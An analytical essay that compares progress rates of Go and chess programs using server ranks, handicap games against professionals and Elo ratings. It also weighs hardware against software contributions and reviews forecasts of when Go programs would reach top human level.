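Old games count less than new ones, and so do games against people whose ranks are uncertain. Each result also affects the opponent's rank, so the server recalculates everyone's rank continually. Finally, according to KGS's *Anchors*, it shifts all the ranks together so that they run from about 30 kyu to 9 dan.

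The main advantage over a match is the number of games. If a rank is worth 106 Elo points, the width of 1 dan in the revised European formula, *k* is about 0.61. The standard error of a rank based on *n* games at fair handicaps is then about

2 / (*k*√*n*) ranks

A program's rank estimated from three games, the length of an Ing prize match, has an error of 1.9 ranks. The error falls to 0.7 ranks with twenty games and 0.1 with a thousand. Programs can easily play a thousand games. *A Curious Case Study in KGS Ranks* describes a GNU Go account that played about 17,000 rated games in six months.

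A server rank also averages over many opponents, only some of whom know the program's weaknesses, whereas the 14-rank gap between HandTalk's results in 1997 came from only a few people. One person who has studied a program therefore has less influence on its server rank, and some servers limit that influence further. Pandanet, which runs the Internet Go Server (IGS), does not rate games between players more than three ranks apart, so Gailly's wins at 17 and 20 stones would not have counted there.

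### GNU Go on the older servers

Server ranks for programs in the 1990s are scarce, and a rank from the early 2000s needs careful interpretation. Farneback (2003), in *rating inflation on NNGS*, reported on GNU Go's mailing list that the program was now 8 kyu on NNGS, another Go server. Its rank had risen because NNGS raised everyone's rating by two stones on 16 July 2003, after polling some players about the level of its ranks. The program had not improved, but comparing its ranks before and after that day would suggest two years of progress at Grace's rate.

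Some later progress was probably real. Dan (2003), a GNU Go developer, noticed in November that the program's NNGS rating had started to rise again at about the time they released version 3.5.2. He did not say how much it rose.

Some programs were stronger than GNU Go in 2003. Hunt (2003), in *Result and SGF of GIFU CHALLENGE 2003*, placed it just behind Many Faces on a ladder of games between programs, and both had just lost to KCC Igo, Haruka, Go4++ and Goemate at Gifu. The leaders were therefore probably somewhat stronger than 8 kyu on the NNGS scale.

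Programs on IGS in 2003 are often said to have ranked 20 to 15 kyu, a figure credited to Peter Shotwell's book *Go! More than a Game*, published that year. But GNU Go's rank on NNGS was 7 to 12 ranks higher, or 5 to 10 before the July adjustment. The two servers had different scales, and the book may describe programs that were already a few years old. Even so, the NNGS rank is better evidence because it is dated and comes from someone who worked on the program. It is also much closer to the level of about 10 kyu that reviews and games suggested for the late 1990s.

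A later version, GNU Go 3.8, held 7 kyu on KGS, according to *Conditions for Entry*, the rules for the server's computer tournaments. If KGS and NNGS ranks were roughly equal, further work on this hand-written program had improved it by about one rank since July 2003.

### Zen's ranks on KGS

Programs were entering computer tournaments on KGS by 2005. Grace charted the entrants' ranks up to 2013 in three groups. She plotted the first two, which end in 2008, in kyu. For 2009 to 2013, she included only programs that had reached a dan rank at some point. She recorded the ranks on tournament dates, but they were based on all of a program's rated play on the server.

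The tournament records give no rank for many strong programs. In the results KGS published for one tournament, at least eight entrants had no rank, including Crazy Stone, which finished second. A trend line drawn through the highest-ranked entrants would therefore have left it out.

Sensei's Library kept a better record of the leaders, listing when a program first reached a rank and held it for at least 20 rated games in a row. yoyoma (2010) announced in *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* that Zen19 was the first program to hold 3 dan in this way. It had also been the first at 1 and 2 dan. Zen19 was an account of Zen, a Monte Carlo tree search program by the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima.

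| Rank on KGS | Date | Program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dan | about mid-2009 | Zen |
| 2 dan | by August 2010 | Zen |
| 3 dan | August 2010 | Zen |
| 5 dan | by June 2011 | Crazy Stone for a few days, then Zen |
| 6 dan | about March 2012 | Zen |

The first date, for Zen reaching 1 dan, is approximate. It comes from the thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, where yoyoma announced the 5-dan rank and another participant recalled that Zen had reached 1 dan only about two years earlier. The 6-dan rank comes from the British Go Association, which mentions it alongside events of March 2012.

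Zen gained two ranks in the ten months from August 2010 to June 2011, a rate of 2.4 a year. It gained five ranks in the roughly 2¾ years from mid-2009 to March 2012, or 1.8 a year. The rate for the best program of each year is almost the same, because Zen held or shared the highest rank in all four years.

A result from a human tournament extends the series back one more year. Many Faces, which by then also used Monte Carlo tree search, entered the Cotsen Open in September 2008. Running on two cores, it won three of five even games against players of 3 to 5 kyu, according to computer-go.info. That suggests a rank of about 3 kyu, with an error of nearly two ranks. American and KGS ranks are close, so the best program would have gained about eight ranks in three and a half years, or 2.3 a year.

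Grace estimated lower rates. She found that Zen19 improved by close to one dan a year, and she thought the dates from Sensei's Library confirmed about a stone a year for leading programs in general. Her Zen series uses a single account's average rank at each month's tournaments, while the list of firsts uses whichever version of Zen ranked highest. By 2011 that was Zen19D, which ran on six computers at once.

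### Fast games and more computers

Zen19D ran on a group of computers with a total of 26 cores at 3 to 4 GHz. In February 2010 Zen had run on a Mac Pro with eight cores at 2.26 GHz. The combined clock speed of all the cores was 18 GHz for the Mac and 86 GHz for the group, a ratio of 4.7, or about 2.2 doublings. In tests, other Go programs had gained 100 Elo points per doubling. At that rate, the extra computing would be worth about 220 points.

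The difference between 3 and 5 dan is 271 points in the revised European formula. If Zen19 was still using something like the Mac in August 2010, up to four-fifths of its gain over the next ten months could have come from hardware. The share was probably smaller, because the six computers worked over a network and the tests were against other programs. Still, Grace's figure of about one dan a year is a better guide to how fast the program itself improved than the 2.4 dan a year of the fastest stretch.

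The high ranks also came from fast games. Zen19D's games gave each player nine periods of 15 seconds, in practice about 15 seconds a move. Its operators estimated that it was 5 dan at that speed and 4 dan in longer games. yoyoma also thought such programs were typically about one stone weaker at slower time limits.

The difference had been larger the year before. In August 2010, when Zen19 held 3 dan, Zen19N, which allowed 30 minutes plus extra time, was on the border between 1 kyu and 1 dan. Zen therefore seems to have gained three or more ranks at slow speeds by the following June, compared with two at fast speeds. But the 4-dan figure is only an estimate, and the slow and fast versions may have run on different computers.

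With more time, a program can run more playouts and should play better, but its rank falls because people gain even more. Mike Novack suggested in the thread on Zen's 3-dan rank that a person can play the easy moves quickly and save time for a difficult position, whereas a program gains less from a longer limit. The effect was small for Many Faces, which Ingo Althöfer put about half a rank lower at 30 seconds a move than at 10.

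Some people in that thread did not believe the ranks. One had watched Many Faces, then ranked 1 dan, repeatedly play out ladders that were bound to fail. A ladder is a chase in which every move threatens to capture the fleeing stones, and even weak players can usually see how a short one will end. He thought most of the program's moves were below 5-kyu level. Althöfer replied that a Monte Carlo program chooses moves by their estimated chance of winning, regardless of the margin of victory or defeat, so it often starts playing desperate moves once that chance falls to 40 per cent or less.

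Novack answered that a program which wins half its games against 1 dans is a 1 dan, no matter how its moves look. He was right about what a rank measures, but those games were mostly fast and played against people who had little at stake.

### Handicap games against professionals

Games with professionals were slower and more public. This table, drawn from the list on computer-go.info, shows each time a program beat a professional on the full board with a smaller handicap than in any earlier win. The last column converts each win to an amateur rank using Wedd's rules, as for the Ing matches.

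| Date | Handicap | Professional | Program | Cores | Rank implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | 9 | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | MoGo | 3,200 | 1 kyu |
| September 2008 | 8 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | Crazy Stone | 8 | 1 kyu |
| December 2008 | 7 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | Crazy Stone | 8 | 1 dan |
| February 2009 | 6 | Li-Chen Chien, 1 dan | MoGo | 640 | 1 dan |
| August 2011 | 5 | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | Zen | 26 | 3½ dan |
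| March 2012 | 4 | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | Zen | 22 | 5½ dan |

The handicap fell by five stones in 3.6 years, or 1.4 stones a year. Allowing for the professionals' ranks raises the rate slightly, to about 1.5. The implied ranks also agree fairly well with KGS. Zen's implied rank was 3½ dan in the summer of 2011, close to its operators' estimate of 4 dan for longer games, and 5½ dan in March 2012, when its KGS rank in fast games was 6 dan.

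The handicap fell very unevenly, however, with three of the five stones coming in the first six months and no new low in the next two and a half years. Programs can hardly have improved by three stones in half a year. Nobody had tried them at lower handicaps before, and the professional who lost at six stones had a much lower rank than the one who lost at nine. According to the British Go Association, Kim estimated after his loss that MoGo was 2 to 3 amateur dan, two or three ranks above what the handicap implies.

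A record like this also includes only wins. Kim played MoGo twice more six weeks later, giving it seven stones, and won both games. In the first, MoGo spent moves 39 to 73 chasing a ladder that did not work. From September 2008 to February 2009, programs won only three of 11 games against professionals at seven stones. In 2012, Zen won five of six games at four stones.

These results give a rough lower limit on the rate of progress. If programs were winning fewer than half their games at seven stones and Zen was later winning more than half at four, the fair handicap fell by more than three stones in about three and a half years, or at least 0.9 stones a year. The samples are small, however. At a fair handicap, a program would win three or fewer of 11 games about one time in nine, and it would win at least five of six about as often.

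### The same professionals, two or three years later

Professional ranks are a poor guide to how strong the programs' opponents were. Professionals keep their rank even after their play declines, and a young 1 dan may be stronger than many higher-ranked players. In October 2010 Rina Fujisawa, a 12-year-old 1 dan, gave the program Erica six stones and won. The next month the program Zen beat Aoba, a 4 dan, with the same handicap.

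Two professionals played programs often enough for their handicap results to be compared over time without using ranks. Aoba lost to Crazy Stone at eight stones in September 2008, beat Zen at six in 2009, and lost to Zen at six in November 2010. The handicap in Aoba's losses therefore fell by two stones in 2.2 years. Chun-Hsun Chou, a 9 dan, lost one of four games against MoGo at seven stones in February 2009 and lost to Zen at four in June 2012, a fall of three stones in 3.3 years. Both rates come to 0.9 stones a year.

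These rates may be slight underestimates, since both professionals were gaining experience against programs. Chou had played MoGo, Many Faces, Zen, Fuego and Pachi by the end of 2011. Each rate also depends on only two games, and a different result in either would change it a good deal.

### Supercomputers and exhibition games

Hardware cannot explain the overall trend, although the number of cores in these games varied by a factor of 400. MoGo used 3,200 cores when it won with a handicap of nine stones, and Zen used 22 when it won with four. Between those two wins, Crazy Stone did better than MoGo had, on an ordinary eight-core computer.

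That makes Crazy Stone's win in December 2008 a better starting point. From then until Zen's win at four stones, the implied strength rose by 4.7 ranks in 3¼ years, or 1.4 a year. Going from eight cores to 22 is about 1.5 doublings, which adds perhaps one rank. Without that rank, the rate is about 1.1 a year, some of which must still come from faster cores.

Most of these games were exhibitions at congresses and conferences, and the British Go Association doubted how seriously professionals took them. John Fairbairn (2010), in *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!*, had seen the same thing in shogi (Japanese chess). A computer he had worked on beat a professional playing without four of his pieces, and the team knew the professional was being kind to them. Fairbairn expected the ranks of Go programs to fall once people could buy them and learn their habits, as he had seen with his first chess computer.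 Zen's rank rose instead, though its author kept improving the program.

Even the time limits are sometimes uncertain. For Takemiya's two games against Zen, computer-go.info lists three hours per player, but at that limit two games on the same day could have lasted 12 hours.

The one longer match against a prepared opponent was in January 2012, when Zen beat John Tromp, an amateur 2 dan, 3–1. They played on even terms, with 90 minutes each plus extra time, and Zen ran on a single machine with 12 cores. Tromp had beaten Many Faces 4–0 in December 2010.

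## The two rates on one scale

According to Grace's 2013 report, chess programs had gained about fifty Elo points a year for four decades and Go programs about one stone a year for three, with faster computers supplying roughly half of the progress in each. One stone a year is close to Go's average from 1991 to 2012, but Go programs barely improved for nine of those years. In Elo points, Go's average gain over those two decades was higher than that of chess. The evidence that faster computers supplied half of the progress is much weaker, especially for Go.

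### What the 2013 figures rest on

The best evidence for the chess figure is the SSDF list, whose top rating rose about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. Those years cover only about half of the four decades. For the rest, Grace relied on Coles's graph, which gives 40 points a year, and on a chart of well-known programs that Luke Muehlhauser compiled in 2011. Muehlhauser took many of his early ratings from Moravec's book, whose sources are unknown. Before 1985 the true rate could easily have been 40 points a year.

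The Go figure depends on informed guesses for the 1980s, the Ing matches for the 1990s and KGS ranks from 2005, which do not share a scale. The Ing matches put HandTalk at about 5½ kyu in 1997, while GNU Go, after years of further work, held only 7 kyu on KGS. GNU Go was never the strongest program, but most of that difference comes from how the two were measured. Programs also played almost no recorded games against people in the years between the Ing and KGS series, so a stall in progress then is easy to miss.

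Grace had several conflicting estimates of how much of the progress in chess came from hardware, and called them "very noisy". One came from the SSDF's change of computer in 2008, when the average program gained 120 points. The new machine had four times as many cores, twice the clock speed and a 64-bit operating system. From other ratings, Grace put each doubling of processors at 30 to 60 points and the 64-bit system at about 30, which left no more than 30 for the doubled clock speed, whereas people on chess forums expected 60.

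The Go claim is based on tests of MoGo, FatMan and Pachi, in which doubling the playouts added about 100 Elo points. All three programs used playouts, so the tests provide no evidence about the hand-written programs of the first two decades.

Even "half" is at one end of Grace's own range. Across all six fields in her report, she estimated that gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware, which puts the hardware share between 1/(1 + 1), or 50 per cent, and 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67 per cent. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the range "with low confidence" and adds that the project has not recently examined the subject carefully. Grace described her report as a collection of first glances. In an online discussion of it, one reader guessed that she had chosen the six fields mainly because their data were easy to get. Choosing them that way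 would matter for general conclusions about algorithms but not much for a comparison between Go and chess.

### A stone a year, period by period

The table starts in 1991 because Go ranks before then are mostly guesswork. The chess column uses the program at the top of the SSDF list at the end of each year, starting with 1990.

| Period | Ranks gained in Go | Ranks a year | Elo points a year, Go | Elo points a year, chess |
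|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 to 1997 | 6 to 7 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 50 to 70 | 40 |
| 1997 to 2006 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 20 | 54 |
| 2006 to 2012 | 11 to 12 | 1.8 to 2.0 | 175 to 200 | 53 |
| 1991 to 2012 | 17 to 22 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 70 to 80 | 49 |

The first row comes from the Ing matches. The handicap fell by six stones, but the implied rank rose by seven because the later opponents were stronger. The Elo gain depends on the programs' actual ranks. Taken at face value, the matches show a rise from 12½ to 5½ kyu, or 409 Elo points. If the programs had only reached 10 kyu by 1997, as most other evidence suggests, and had gained six ranks, the rise was 293 points.

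For the second period, the lower figure is based on the nine-stone Ing matches, which programs kept losing. The upper figure is based on an assumed rise from 10 kyu to 7 kyu. That is consistent with GNU Go's rank of 8 kyu on the NNGS server in 2003, when the leading programs were somewhat stronger than GNU Go. The assumed rise of three stones is a little more than the two that Fotland estimated for his experimental version.

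The third row runs from 7 kyu to Zen's rank in early 2012, which was 6 dan in fast games and probably about 5 dan in slow ones. The 7 kyu figure is the least certain number in the table. If the best programs had already reached 5 kyu in 2006, they gained 0.6 ranks a year in the second period and 1.7 in the third, so progress was still clearly faster in the third period.

The last row allows for two readings of the whole record. On Wedd's scale, programs went from 12½ kyu in 1991 to 5½ dan in 2012, a gain of 17 ranks. If the Ing matches overstated the early programs' strength and they started near 17 kyu, the gain to 6 dan was 22 ranks. Either way, the average yearly gain is close to Grace's figure. But extrapolating a stone a year from 1997 would have given an estimate about six ranks too high for 2006.

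Chess progress was steadier. The SSDF leader gained 319 points after 2006, but judging by Deep Rybka 3's ratings on the old and new machines, 161 of them came from the association's single change of computer in 2008. On CCRL, which adjusts for hardware, the best single-processor program gained 40 points a year.

### From stones to Elo points

Because ranks are wider near the top, the same gain in stones can mean very different gains in Elo. On the European scale, 15 kyu is 600 and 10 kyu is 1100, so under the revised formula these five ranks are worth

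2800 × log₁₀((3300 − 600)/(3300 − 1100)) = 249 Elo points

Calculated the same way, a rise from 1 dan (2100) to 6 dan (2600) comes to 655 points. The table adds the five ranks below 15 kyu and shows the result under the federation's earlier formula.

| Five ranks gained | Elo points, revised formula | Points a year at one rank a year | Points a year, earlier formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu to 15 kyu | 207 | 41 | 92 |
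| 15 kyu to 10 kyu | 249 | 50 | 106 |
| 1 dan to 6 dan | 655 | 131 | 194 |

A Go program that gained one rank a year would therefore have improved more slowly than chess programs while it was weaker than about 13 kyu, at the same rate around that level, and more than twice as fast among the dan ranks. The result at kyu level depends on the revised formula, which has better support than the earlier one. Under the earlier formula, the program would have improved faster than chess programs from the start.

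Programs reached the dan ranks, where a stone is worth more Elo points, just as they began gaining stones faster, so the two effects multiplied. The lowest rate measured after 2008 was 0.9 stones a year, from games against professionals who played programs more than once. Between 1 and 5 dan, even that rate is worth about 110 Elo points a year.

Even on a common scale, an Elo point doesn't represent the same difference in skill in Go as in chess. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one in both games, but the odds that a given difference in skill produces depend partly on how long a game lasts. Suppose one player beats another in 60 per cent of games, a lead of 70 points. If they count a best-of-three match as one game, the stronger player wins 65 per cent of the time and leads by 106 points, although neither has improved. A Go game has about 240 moves and a chess game about 80, so a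 small difference in skill has more chances to affect the result in Go. Draws, which are common in chess and rare in Go, also complicate the comparison.

One way around this is to divide each rate by the distance from a beginner to the best human player, since a longer game would stretch that distance too. In chess the distance is 2,051 points, from about 800 for a beginner to Kasparov's 2,851. In Go, by the revised formula, it is about 2,660 points from 20 kyu to professional 9 dan, or about 2,990 from 30 kyu, although the formula is an extrapolation for players that weak. The leading chess program gained 2.4 per cent of the human range a year from 1990 to 2012, and Go programs gained between 2.3 and 3.0 per cent a year from 1991 to 2012. On this measure the average rates were about the same, and Go's could have been slightly higher.

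### Years to cross the human range

A cruder comparison counts the years programs took to get from beginner level to the top. AI Impacts estimated about 49 years for chess, from 1957 to 2006. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimated more than 30 years for Go, from some time before 1987 to 2017.

The starting dates are uncertain in both games. The chess date depends on Moravec's unsourced rating of 800 for Alex Bernstein's 1957 program. The Go date comes from guesses by Fotland and Sensei's Library, which suggest only that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. If it already played like a beginner, the crossing took 49 years, the same as in chess. Nobody seems to know how well it played, so the Go figure could be from 30 to 49 years.

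The ending dates use different standards. For chess, AI Impacts used the year when a program's rating first passed the highest human one. Counting Deep Blue's match win in 1997 instead would shorten the chess crossing to 40 years. In Go, AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, but Grace did not treat that match as decisive. She relied on a newer version, which by October had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100, equivalent to a lead of 363 Elo points. If the May version could have won more than 11 per cent of its games against Ke Jie, the newer one would be the favourite against him under the Elo formula.

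By this measure Go programs improved at least as fast as chess programs, and possibly much faster. They still lagged because they started later and from a lower level, and then made almost no progress for nine years. In 1985 the SSDF leader, at 1,827 points, was already halfway from beginner to world champion, while the best Go programs were probably near 20 kyu, close to the bottom of the human range. By 2012 Go programs had reached 5 or 6 dan, between 63 and 70 per cent of the way up from 20 kyu.

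The crossing time also includes five years after 2012, during which AlphaGo's programmers changed both the method and the amount of computing. It is therefore weaker evidence of progress in the 1990s and 2000s than the ranks and ratings are. It is mainly useful for checking the idea that Go programs always improved more slowly than chess programs.

### How much faster computers contributed in chess

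Hardware seems to have supplied about half of the gain on the SSDF list from 1985 to 2007, or a little less, and about 30 per cent from 2001 to 2008. People have since tested the split between hardware and software more directly. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano proposed running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones.

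hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tried the first half of this. He compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, good desktop processors had become about eight times faster at running the program. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computing raised it by 189 points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on CCRL and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so hardware accounted for 50 or 30 per cent. The lower figure is probably the fairer one, because games between versions of the same program exaggerate the gap, and his 189 points appear to come from such games too.

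He then tested a much older program. Rebel 6 had a rating of 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium in 1996. On a modern server, with about 200 times as many positions to examine for each move, it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest. hippke estimated Stockfish's lead at 941 points, give or take 63. Since Stockfish was rated 3,630, that puts the old program at 2,689 on the new machine:

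| Program and computer | Rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 on a 90 MHz Pentium | 2,415 | |
| Rebel 6 on a modern computer | 2,689 | 274 from the computer |
| Stockfish 13 on a modern computer | 3,630 | 941 from the program |

By this count, hardware accounted for only 23 per cent of the progress over about 25 years. He explained that the result differed from the Stockfish test because each doubling of speed helps an old program less than the previous doubling did, so the share credited to software grows with the length of the comparison. The average gain was 36 points per doubling, close to the 39 implied by Coles's figure for strong programs.

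The 23 per cent is approximate, because the first rating comes from the SSDF list and the last from CCRL. If one list rated programs 100 points higher than the other, the gain from hardware would be 174 or 374 points instead of 274, depending on which list was higher, and its share would be 16 or 28 per cent.

The share of the gain credited to hardware also depends on whether the hardware or the software is upgraded first. In his earlier tests, described in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke slowed Stockfish 8 from the speed of a modern computer to that of a 300 MHz Pentium II from 1997, and its rating fell from 3,400 to about 3,000. The leading SSDF program of 1997 had 2,418 points, so better software added about 580 points on the old machine, and faster hardware added the remaining 400, or 41 per cent of the total. This estimate is also rough because the ratings come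 from different lists, but its direction is plausible. A newer program may make better use of a faster computer than an old one does, in which case part of the gain comes from the two together.

Counting in computing power instead of Elo points gives another answer. Rebel needed about 800 times as much time per move as Stockfish 13 to play it evenly. Better software was therefore worth a factor of 800 at that level, and better hardware a factor of 200. Since the factors multiply, the fair comparison is between their logarithms:

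hardware share = log 200 / (log 200 + log 800) = 44 per cent

The same calculation for Stockfish 3 and 13, with factors of 8 for hardware and about 32 for software, gives hardware a share of 38 per cent. This is valid only if the software advantage is the same factor at any speed, which is doubtful over so wide a range. On this measure the half-and-half split was not far wrong for chess, but in Elo points over 25 years it overstated hardware's share.

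Chess program ratings have continued to rise since these tests. *PAWN* (2026), a paper on the values of chess pieces, gives 2,747 for the original Stockfish and 3,692 for Stockfish 18. The 945-point difference also reflects any changes in the computers and rating lists, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better programs.

### How much they contributed in Go

Grace's figure of "around half" for hardware's share of the progress in Go is reasonable for a program that uses playouts, plays at dan level and gains one stone a year. If each doubling of speed adds 100 Elo points and speed doubles every 18 to 24 months, faster computers add 50 to 67 points a year. A stone is worth 106 points at 1 dan, so hardware would supply 47 to 63 per cent of the yearly gain. Averaged from 1 to 6 dan, a stone is worth 131 points, and hardware's share falls to between 38 and 51 per cent.

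At 10 kyu a stone is worth only 57 points, so the same calculation would put hardware's share of the progress at 88 to 118 per cent. That share makes no sense for the programs that played at that level, because they used hand-written knowledge and gained little from extra speed in the years before 2006. They probably gained more from speed in the 1990s, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

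Go programs gained about 1,050 to 1,210 Elo points in the six years after 2006. Ordinary computers doubled in speed three or four times in that period. At 100 points per doubling, this would have been worth 300 to 400 points, or 25 to 38 per cent of the gain. Zen's operators also connected several computers, which raises the hardware share. But the figure of 100 points per doubling came from games between programs and may be too high for games against people, which would lower the share.

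The order of the upgrades matters in Go even more than in chess. GNU Go on a computer from 2012 would probably still have been around 7 kyu. The 2012 version of Zen on an ordinary computer from 2006 would have lost those 300 to 400 points and dropped from 6 dan to between 3 and 4 dan. Hardware therefore contributes almost nothing if the computer is upgraded first, but a quarter or more of the improvement if the program is. Monte Carlo tree search was valuable partly because it let Go programs use computing power that earlier ones had wasted, and a single percentage for three decades cannot show how much the hardware gain depended on the software.

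### Computing power and ratings across both games

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the ratings and computing power of many chess and Go programs and fitted a line through each set. They did not run the old programs themselves. The chess programs date from 1957 to 2019. For Go, they used games against people, many taken from Wedd's list, and examined computing power from 1990 onward.

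| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Rating points gained a year | 37.6 | 84 |
| Growth in computing power a year | 38% | 95% |
| Rating points per tenfold increase in computing | 242 | 246 |
| Variation in ratings that computing power explains | 88% | 49% |

The chess rate is lower than Grace's but close to Coles's 40 points a year, as expected for a series that starts in the 1950s. The 242 points per tenfold increase equal 73 per doubling. The Deep Blue team expected 200 points from a tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling, when it planned the machine that would play Kasparov.

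The figures for the two games, 242 and 246, are nearly equal but probably in different units. Thompson and colleagues worked out each Go program's rank from its opponent and handicap, then converted the ranks to ratings on the European Go Federation's scale, which gives every rank 100 points, whatever it is worth in Elo. On that scale, 84 points a year is about 0.84 ranks, close to Grace's figure of one stone a year. The 246 points per tenfold increase are about 2½ ranks, which are worth 144 Elo points to a program at 10 kyu and 279 to one at 1 dan.

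The paper gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,135, but the revised European formula breaks down at 3,300, so that rating must come from another scale. Including it in the same fitted line would make the Go trend steeper.

On their figures, computing power would account for most of the rise in both games. In chess, computing power grew by 0.14 powers of ten a year. At 242 points per power of ten, that gives 34 points a year, or 90 per cent of the yearly gain. In Go, it grew by 0.29 powers of ten a year, which at 246 points each gives 71 points, or 85 per cent. These shares would contradict Grace's split, and hippke's tests even more strongly.

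The fitted lines can't separate the effects of hardware and software, however, because both improved over the same years. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and each doubling adds 40 points, while better software adds 30 points a year. Ratings then rise by 50 points a year, or 100 per doubling. Someone who plotted ratings against computing power would find a perfect line with a slope of 100 points per doubling and attribute the whole gain to hardware, although hardware supplied only 40 per cent of it. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they attribute progress to computing power together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

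For the same reason, the 88 and 49 per cent should be read as measures of how closely the programs lie to the fitted line, not as shares of progress. Go programs lie further from it partly because a rank estimated from one or two handicap games can easily be wrong by several stones, an error that has nothing to do with hardware or software.

Two rising trends can match by accident, so Thompson and colleagues also tested whether a larger increase in computing power from one entry to the next went with a larger increase in rating. In Go, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 209 points, but this explained only 24 per cent of the variation in rating gains. In chess, the effect fell to 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and explained 3 per cent of the variation.

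The chess result from this second test is hard to trust. Its typical error is 1,767 points, but the ratings in the whole series range only from novice level to 3,547, so successive programs could hardly differ by that much on average. The Go result looks sounder, but big increases in computing often coincided with new software in Go too. For example, MoGo's programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search and by 2008 were running it on a supercomputer.

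## Forecasts drawn from the two trends, 1997 to 2016

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, people began to forecast when a program would beat the best Go players. The dates they gave that year ranged from before 2020 to about 2100. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. Using 2017, Grace's preferred date for superhuman Go, would change the errors below by only a year.

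### Guesses after Deep Blue

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told the science writer George Johnson in 1997, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go." He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program within a few months. Deep Blue had won at chess mainly by searching, but Johnson thought a Go program would also need something like human intuition for patterns. In a 2016 article by Johnson, carried by the Deccan Herald, Hut admitted that he had been "way off".

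Hut was roughly right about how weak the programs were. If the best of them played at about 10 kyu, they were 18 ranks below a professional 9 dan on Wedd's scale. Closing that gap in a hundred years would mean gaining 0.18 ranks a year, but programs had just gained about one rank a year in the Ing matches. At that rate they would have caught up at the end of 2015. That date is almost exactly right, but only because six years of unusually fast progress happened to offset a nine-year stall. Starting from the Ing result of 5½ kyu, the same rate would have given a forecast of 2011.

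David Levy, the chess master who lost to Deep Thought in 1989, correctly named 1997 as the first year in which a program would win a match against the world chess champion. For Go, he expected this to take until about 2035. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he attributed the longer wait to the number of possible moves and to strong players' inability to explain why one position is better than another, which meant programmers couldn't write those judgments down as rules. His explanation fit the 1990s well, but he kept his forecast even after programs began using playouts in 2006 to judge positions without such rules.

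The best forecast of 1997 came from the Foresight Exchange, a betting game. In August, Hal Finney reported in *Re: Computers and games* (1997) that players there gave a computer about a 60 per cent chance of becoming Go champion before 2020. Finney took this to mean that they didn't expect it soon.

### The wager between Cook and Tromp

Also in 1997, the software developer Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan. John Tromp, then a Dutch 1 kyu, thought their answers were optimistic and wondered whether they would bet $1,000 on them. He offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted. The website computer-go.info, which describes the bet, rates the best programs of 1997 at around 1 kyu, which is almost certainly several ranks too high.

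At one rank a year, a program of 10 kyu in 1997 would have reached 4 dan by the end of 2010. That should have been enough for Cook to win his bet, even though Tromp had improved to European 2 dan by then.

The original terms allowed any computer that Cook could bring to the playing site. Nobody in 1997 could specify how powerful that computer might be, so the two men had to negotiate. Cook thought a couple of good machines would be reasonable but a cluster of 20 would not. They agreed that he would use a computer in the room for the first two games and could connect to a remote one after that.

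Zen was probably the strongest program available, but its author did not enter it. In a forum poll, *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 voters expected Tromp to win and seven expected the computer to. The match, by then shortened to seven games, was played in London at the end of December. Tromp won the bet by beating Many Faces in the first four games.

Tromp agreed to a rematch in January 2012, which the American Go E-Journal announced as a five-game match on KGS, and Zen won 3–1. A player facing an equal opponent would do at least that well 31 per cent of the time, so the score alone is weak evidence that Zen was stronger, though it agrees with Zen's rank on the server. Tromp had won his bet with about a year to spare, largely because progress in computer Go stalled before 2006.

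### Hsu's plan to search Go like chess

Feng-hsiung Hsu, a key designer of Deep Blue, expected the chess method to work for Go too. In his October 2007 article "Cracking Go", he forecast a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* describes the method as using a computer's ability to calculate vast numbers of outcomes while avoiding its weakness in judgment.

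With 250 moves in each position and perfect move ordering, Hsu's 12-ply alpha-beta search would have to examine about 250⁶, or 2.4 × 10¹⁴, positions. At three minutes a move, that is 1.4 trillion positions a second, nearly three million times the speed of Deep Thought. If speeds doubled every 18 months, reaching that speed would take about 32 years from Deep Thought's match with Levy, or until about 2021. Hsu could have reached it sooner by using more chips, but he would still have needed an evaluation function that was both reliable and very fast.

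Joshua Shriver (2007), in *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, quoted Hsu as organising a graduate student project at Microsoft Research Asia to test his ideas first, with a full-scale machine to follow if it succeeded. Hsu predicted the date correctly, but the program that beat Lee Sedol did not use his method.

### The line a forecaster could have drawn in 2012

By March 2012 there was enough evidence for a simple extrapolation. Zen had beaten Masaki Takemiya, a professional 9 dan, with four stones. A four-stone handicap counts as 3½ ranks, so at one rank a year Zen would have needed no handicap by September 2015. Other rates measured up to 2012 give other dates:

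| Rate assumed | Source of the rate | Level with a 9 dan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 ranks a year | professionals who played programs repeatedly | early 2016 |
| 1.0 | Grace's long-run figure | September 2015 |
| 1.4 | smallest winning handicaps, 2008 to 2012 | September 2014 |
| 1.8 | highest ranks on KGS, 2009 to 2012 | early 2014 |

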